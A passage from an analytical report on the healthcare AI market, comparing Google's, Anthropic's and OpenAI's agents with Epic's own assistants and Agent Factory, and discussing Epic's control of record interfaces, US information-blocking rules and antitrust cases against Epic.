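| Patient charts | No ready-made hospital connector | Connectors to Epic and Oracle Health |
| Prior authorization | Sample skill for customers to adapt | Ready-made skills for providers and insurers |
| Other healthcare skills | FHIR development | Chart synthesis, chart preparation, benefit determination |
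| Release status | Generally available | US preview |

Five of the seven consulting firms that build custom workflows for Google's customers were already on Anthropic's list in January: Accenture, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC and Slalom.

Any company that builds an agent for American insurance work needs Medicare's rules, and OpenAI's public-data plugin covers several of the same databases, so the resemblance does not show that Google copied Anthropic. Google's partners do use Anthropic's MCP, but Anthropic published that standard for anyone to use. The more important difference for a hospital is that Anthropic leaves it more work to do. Anthropic supplied parts and a sample, while Google supplied five workflows and the connections to patient charts that make them useful.

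### Claude since January

Optum is probably the largest healthcare customer Anthropic has won since the launch. Pennic (2026) reported in July that Optum would use Claude in its claims and revenue work (*Optum Partners with Anthropic to Deploy Claude*). Optum is also one of Google's launch customers, and it is unclear how it will divide the work between Google and Anthropic.

In August, Anthropic made its own tool for operating software through the screen generally available. *Claude computer use in healthcare* (Locatelli, 2026) reports that Asteroid, which had early access to the tool, runs thousands of screen-using agents a week in healthcare, eight times as many as six months before. These are a vendor's figures for its own business, and they don't measure how often the agents get things right.

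The federal health department is also a customer. According to Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, its staff had used Claude under a government-wide $1 deal that expired on 31 October, and the department planned to give Anthropic a new contract without competing bids. If the department pays a normal price to keep Claude, it presumably finds it useful, which the $1 deal could not show, but office work in a government department is poor evidence of Claude's usefulness in hospitals.

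Claude Opus 4.5 was Anthropic's newest model at the January launch, and the company has since released much stronger ones. At launch, Anthropic reported results from MedAgentBench and a test of medical calculations. It does not appear to have published measured results from any hospital or insurer that uses Claude for Healthcare. This makes its evidence weaker than OpenAI's, though much of OpenAI's evidence also comes from tests it ran itself.

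Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, was cautious about agents at a Las Vegas conference on 16 November, the day of OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic’s health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions* (Deans, 2026) reports that he said AI could take over administrative work now, but that acting independently for a patient would require more complete information and more safety testing. He worried, among other things, about how a system responds when a user steers it towards a particular answer. For example, a patient who wants an MRI may describe her pain differently after learning what the insurer requires. Mohiuddin expected the first independent tasks to be low-risk, and stressed that he was giving his own view, not Anthropic's product plans.

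### Selling models through a competitor

Google's platform offers models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a hospital that chooses Google's agent over ChatGPT for Healthcare could still pay indirectly for an OpenAI model. It is unclear whether all five ready-made healthcare skills can run on the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

This brings the laboratories customers they might never have reached. A hospital that already stores its data with Google can use Claude without setting up another supplier's software, and Google handles the connectors and much of the support. In January, Anthropic described Claude as the only leading model available from all three big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A hospital's choice of cloud therefore matters less to Anthropic than to Google.

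The risk for Anthropic and OpenAI is that Google controls the relationship with the hospital. Google charges for the agent, holds the hospital's custom skills and can choose the default model for each task. If it sends the easy tasks to its own cheap models, Anthropic and OpenAI get paid only for the hard ones. Once Gemini is good enough, Google could use it for the hard tasks too, and the nurse who reads the summaries might not notice. By contrast, staff at a hospital that uses ChatGPT directly know the product by name and would object to losing it.

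Letting customers switch models partly protects Google if its own models fall behind. In PhysicianBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than GPT-5.5. A hospital that saw those results could switch models and keep Google's agent, but without that option it might leave altogether. Google has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it benefits somewhat if customers choose Claude.

In return, Google gives up part of its margin and makes it easy for customers to compare models. If a hospital tests chart summaries on three models and Claude's are the best, it learns that it can get the part it values most elsewhere. Its remaining reasons to stay with Google are the connectors and the work it has put into skills, but OpenAI now has an Epic connection too.

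The laboratories are in a similar position with some of their own customers. In January, Constellation Research's *OpenAI doubles down on health, targets providers and patients* predicted that both would compete and cooperate with other software and cloud companies. Abridge and Ambience build their products on OpenAI's models, while ChatGPT for Healthcare drafts clinical documents for the same hospitals. If OpenAI added a scribe that listened to visits, Abridge would be buying its most important component from a direct rival. Abridge could protect itself by making its software work well with Claude or Gemini too.

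## Epic's own agents and its control over access to records

Epic Systems is a private company in Wisconsin that sells EHRs. Google, OpenAI and Amazon all depend on its software to reach patients' charts, so Epic largely decides what they can do. It also competes with them by selling AI that does much of the same work as their agents.

In 2025, Epic had 43.7% of US acute care hospitals (those that treat serious short-term illness and injury), Oracle Health had 21.9% and MEDITECH had 14.7%, according to figures from the research firm KLAS in TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. Epic's share of hospitals understates its importance because its customers tend to be large. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic sees biggest year for hospital EHR growth* reports that Epic had 42.3% of hospitals but 54.9% of beds in 2024. Only two health systems with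 more than 10 hospitals chose a new EHR for the whole organisation in 2025, and both chose Epic.

Epic also reports that more than 325 million patients have records in its software. That presumably includes anyone who once had an X-ray at an Epic hospital, so it doesn't mean Epic holds nearly every American's full history.

### Art, Emmie and Penny

Epic has an assistant for each of three groups: Art for clinicians, Emmie for patients and Penny for billing staff.

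Art summarises a patient's chart before a visit, including notes that other organisations share through Care Everywhere, Epic's record exchange. If the knee patient's cardiologist shares records that way, Art could find the apixaban without Google's help. More than 300 health organisations used these summaries by August 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic also planned for Art to answer clinicians' questions from notes, orders, medications, imaging and billing data (Becker's Hospital Review's *What Epic is signaling for 2026*).

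Epic released its ambient scribe, Chart with Art, in February 2026. Epic developed it with Microsoft, according to HealthLeaders' *Epic's Grand AI Gamble*, although it competes with Microsoft's Dragon Copilot. Clinicians in more than 70 specialties use it, and nurses use a bedside version at 11 health systems. The trials that found modest time savings from scribes tested other companies' products.

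Emmie works inside MyChart, Epic's patient portal, where it answers billing questions and reschedules appointments. Since March, a feature called Ask Emmie has also answered health questions using the patient's record. Penny suggests billing codes and helps with prior authorization and appeals. Epic's *Real Results Right Now* describes plans for Penny to finish coding sessions and submit appeals on its own, within limits each hospital sets. Google's agent only drafts appeals for staff to review.

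In March, Epic said that more than 85% of its customers used its AI. Epic offers about 120 AI features, so a hospital that has switched on one may count the same as one that uses 50.

### Agent Factory

Epic previewed Agent Factory in March 2026 as a platform for building, running and monitoring AI agents. A hospital can adapt one of Epic's agents or build its own in a visual editor, without writing code, and give it local policies to follow. Early adopters are using Agent Factory, and Epic plans a wide release in 2027. One early adopter, ECU Health, built an agent that summarises requests to transfer patients, and Epic estimates that it saves 20 hours a week.

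Agent Factory does much the same job as Google's custom skills. Advisory Board's *What happened at this year's Epic user group meeting* (2026) describes Epic as moving from supporting workflows to orchestrating them, which is also how Google presents Gemini for healthcare, and warns that hospitals could become too dependent on one vendor. Advisory Board belongs to Optum, a Google launch customer that also sells consulting to hospitals, but the concern is reasonable because a hospital that builds 40 agents in Agent Factory will probably have to rebuild them if it leaves Epic.

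Epic is also developing Curiosity, a family of models that learn from patient records in its research database and predict events such as readmission or stroke. Twenty organisations are checking its predictions, and Epic plans to include it in the EHR in March 2027.

### What Epic's results measure

Most of the results below come from Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents* (2026). The 68% and 73% figures come from its August report. Epic or its customers supplied all of these results.

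| Reported result | Where | What is known of the design |
|---|---|---|
| 68% said summaries with outside notes showed them new information they would otherwise have missed | Epic's customers | Survey of users, number unclear |
| Discharge summaries finished 20% to 30% faster | Several organisations | Comparison unclear |
| Up to 32% less time on documentation and communication | Riverside Health | A maximum, comparison unclear |
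| 69% of lung cancers found early | The Christ Hospital | Compared with a national average of 46% |
| 42% less time to submit drug prior authorizations | Summit Health | Apparently before and after |
| More than 20% fewer coding-related denials | Penny's most active users | Apparently before and after, in a selected group |
| 58% fewer billing messages | Rush University Medical Center | Apparently before and after |
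| 73% fewer billing messages | Community Health Network | At most seven weeks of use |
| Almost 750 staff hours saved | Ochsner Health | 14,900 appointments that patients rescheduled with Emmie |

Art may not have caused the lung cancer result. It picks out unexpected findings in radiology reports so that staff can follow them up, which is sensible because a small lung nodule on a scan for a broken rib is easy to forget. But cancers that doctors find by chance tend to be at an earlier stage than those that cause symptoms, and a hospital with a good screening programme could beat the national average without AI. The Christ Hospital's own rate before it used Art would be a better comparison than the national average.

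Ochsner's 750 hours work out to three minutes per appointment, so the figure is probably the number of appointments multiplied by the length of a typical call. That's a fair estimate if every patient would otherwise have phoned. By August, Ochsner reported more than 1,000 hours saved over 10 months, or about 23 a week, a little over half of a full-time job. Fierce Healthcare mentions this figure alongside Ask Emmie, but no hospital had that feature until March, so some of the saving must come from older features.

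At Summit Health, staff accepted 92% of Penny's prior authorization responses without edits. The responses may have been correct, or busy staff may have approved them without checking.

The study of Curiosity, which few hospitals can use yet, has the clearest design. Yale researchers tested Curiosity on 3,000 patients who had gone home from an emergency department after abdominal pain. It was better than a conventional machine-learning model at predicting which of them would return and need admission. The study didn't test whether doctors who see these predictions give better care.

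### How an outside agent reads a chart

A company such as Google or OpenAI builds an app that uses Epic's interfaces. The hospital then decides whether to connect the app, and the hospital's Epic team sets it up.

The main interface uses FHIR and covers the usual parts of a chart, including diagnoses, medicines, allergies, lab results and notes. It doesn't give an outside agent everything that Art can use. Epic describes its public interfaces as a subset of its technology for exchanging data, and offers other interfaces under different terms and through different programs. Amazon's phone agent needs both kinds to book an appointment.

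Epic's customers decide which apps to connect to patient records, but Epic decides which interfaces exist, what data they return and which terms apply. Epic argues that its customers control access to the records, although a hospital can't grant access through an interface Epic hasn't built.

The cost is harder to establish because Epic does not appear to publish a full price list. Hospitals need a subscription agreement to use the public interfaces, and Epic sells developers optional technical support by the hour. Federal certification rules from 2020 let a vendor charge the hospital for running the certified interface, but let it charge an outside developer only for optional extras. The hospital therefore probably pays when an agent reads records, either directly or through its Epic contract. The cost could matter more for agents than for older apps. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 made about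 42 tool calls per task. At that rate, 200 tasks a day would mean about 8,400 calls, most of them presumably requests for data.

### Why writing is harder

A nurse can discard a bad summary from an agent that read the wrong medication list, but an agent that writes to the list changes the information that all later doctors, pharmacists and safety software use.

To add apixaban to the knee patient's chart, an agent has to choose the right drug code, dose, form and start date. It should also record where the information came from and check whether the drug is already listed under its brand name, Eliquis. When a nurse makes the entry on screen, Epic can check for drug interactions and show her any warnings. An outside program needs an interface that runs the same checks and sends any warnings to a person. In the first MedAgentBench results, models did much worse on tasks like this than on lookups,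 partly because of strict data formats.

Federal certification requires an EHR to have an interface for reading a standard set of patient data, but not one that lets outside agents edit it. Epic can therefore open the functions it considers safe, such as booking, and keep the rest for its own products. Some of that caution protects patients, but it also protects Art from competition. An outsider can't easily tell which motive explains a particular refusal.

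### The information-blocking rules

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 bans information blocking, which broadly means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. The ban covers vendors of certified EHRs, record-sharing networks and providers. Vendors and networks can face fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to a headline in Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*, developers could also lose their certification. That would be a much bigger threat to Epic than a fine, because hospitals need a certified EHR to avoid cuts in Medicare payments.

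But the exceptions give vendors a lot of room. A vendor can refuse a request to protect privacy or security, charge a reasonable fee, or offer the data in another form if the two sides can't agree on terms. It can also refuse an outside company's request to modify records. That last exception doesn't apply when a hospital asks its own vendor, so a hospital that wants Gemini to update its charts has a stronger legal position than Google does.

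In December 2025, the federal health IT office, ONC, proposed removing the exception for modifying records, according to the National Law Review. McDermott's *ASTP's HTI-5 relaxes certification criteria while tightening information blocking exceptions* concluded that the changes, together with new guidance, would leave fewer grounds for refusing requests. Healthapiguy's *HTI-5* noted that the proposal also referred often to AI agents.

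ONC has not adopted those changes. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported on 26 October that the final rule put off the information-blocking proposals. The rule cuts 14 certification criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*), and most of it takes effect in late December. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, welcomed the extra time to consider information blocking. So for now, Epic can still use the old exception to refuse an outside company that wants to edit charts.

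A company that thinks a vendor is blocking it cannot sue under the federal law. But CM Health Law's *Recent Federal Cases on Information Blocking Violations* (2025) explains that an alleged violation can support a claim of unfair competition under state law. In one case it covers, PointClickCare, which sells EHRs to nursing homes, had used unreadable image puzzles to keep out another company's automated software. An appeals court upheld a preliminary order against PointClickCare in March 2025. The ruling could help companies such as OpenAI, whose agents operate software through the screen, if an EHR vendor tries to block them. A vendor with real evidence of a security risk would have a better defence.

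It is hard to know how common information blocking is. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) describes a federal survey in which fewer exchanges reported the problem, though some companies may still do it often. The survey did not include companies that build AI agents.

### The antitrust cases

Particle Health, a startup that gathers patient records for other companies, sued Epic in September 2024. It accuses Epic of using its EHR market share to suppress competition in software that supplies records to insurers. In September 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed five of the nine claims, as Healthcare Dive reported. Three federal antitrust claims and a claim that Epic interfered with a contract can go forward, but Particle still has to prove them. The outcome matters to Google because Google also sells its agent to insurers.

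CureIS Healthcare, which makes software for managed-care plans, filed a similar suit in May 2025. The Sequoia Project's *CureIS Healthcare, Inc. vs. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

Texas sued Epic in December 2025, alleging that the company delays or denies competitors' access to records and charges customers penalty fees that discourage them from using rival applications, according to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general. Epic denied all the allegations in January and said it would ask the court to dismiss the suit (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pushes back on Texas AG lawsuit*). The Sequoia Project's *Texas v. Epic Systems Corporation* lists the case as pending.

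The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating Epic. In August, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC probes health records giant Epic Systems, sources say* that the agency had asked other health technology companies how Epic grants or withholds access to data. The commission has not announced a case.

Epic's best evidence in its defence is the volume of records it shares. According to PYMNTS, Epic reports more than 725 million exchanges a month, over half of them with other vendors' systems. That volume makes it hard to argue that Epic keeps records from doctors at other hospitals. It is a weaker answer to Particle, because a company can share records freely with hospitals and still obstruct a firm that competes with one of its products.

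Epic also argues that it has to protect patients from companies that lie about why they want records. Epic alleges in its suit against the network Health Gorilla that companies obtained the records of nearly 300,000 patients by claiming to treat them, then marketed the records to personal injury lawyers (The Sequoia Project's *Epic Systems Corporation v. Health Gorilla*). In March 2026, a federal court permanently barred another company, GuardDog, from requesting records through two national exchange frameworks (Epic's *Federal Court Enters Judgment and Issues Permanent Injunction Against GuardDog*, 2026).

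The privacy risk is real, but it applies much less to Google's agent than to companies on a national exchange, which can request patient records from hospitals they have no relationship with. Gemini reads the charts of a hospital that has chosen to use it, under a business associate agreement (BAA) and with the permissions of the hospital's staff.

### Which tasks suit which agent

Epic's agent has the advantage when the information and the next step are both in the chart. The table shows roughly which tasks suit each agent at a hospital that uses Epic.

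| Task | Better placed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for a visit | Epic | Art has more of the chart and appears where the clinician already works |
| Writing notes and updating the chart | Epic | Staff can approve a draft without retyping it |
| Finding an earlier CT scan | Epic, if the other hospital is connected | Epic began exchanging the images themselves in August |
| Summarising records during a change of EHR | Outside agent | It can read the old and new systems, given connectors |
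| Checking benefits or reviewing requests at an insurer | Outside agent | Most of the information is in the insurer's own files |
| Prior authorization | Depends on the insurer | Epic's live checks cover few insurers so far |

The image exchange shows how quickly Epic can add a missing feature. An emergency doctor who needs the images from a New Jersey hospital, not just the report, can now retrieve them with one click if both hospitals are connected. Google has not announced anything similar.

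Either Epic or outside agents could end up handling prior authorization. Four health systems now use a version of Epic's software that checks with the insurer during ordering whether a service needs approval. UnitedHealthcare, Aetna and Network Health take part, and Epic is testing the interface with 16 more payers. When it works, the doctor gets the insurer's own answer, which is better than an agent's reading of a policy document. But a hospital may deal with dozens of insurers, and staff or an outside agent must still use the portals of those without such a connection.

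An outside agent also makes more sense for an organisation with several kinds of system, such as Highmark, or Northwell until it finishes moving to Epic. Art can use outside records that reach Epic, but it can't search an insurer's claims system or another vendor's billing software unless someone connects them. The outside agent needs connections too, and patient matching or permissions can fail at each one.

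Northwell will therefore have less reason to use Gemini to read charts as its Epic project advances. By 2028, it may find that Art summarises charts well enough and that Gemini is worth paying for mainly in insurance work.

### Oracle Health

Oracle Health is in a similar position to Epic but has much less power. It sells an AI agent that drafts notes from visits, and in 2025 it launched a new EHR for clinics designed around AI and voice commands. Its charts are also one of the two sources of hospital records for Google's platform at launch.

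Oracle's share of hospitals fell from 22.9% in 2024 to 21.9% in 2025. Pew, of KLAS, reported a third straight year of falling share and customer satisfaction, and called the new EHR a pivotal test. Oracle therefore has good reason to welcome Google's agent, because a hospital that can get capable AI without replacing its EHR has one less reason to move to Epic. But Oracle also competes with Google in cloud computing, and a hospital whose staff do most of their work through Gemini may care less about which EHR it uses.
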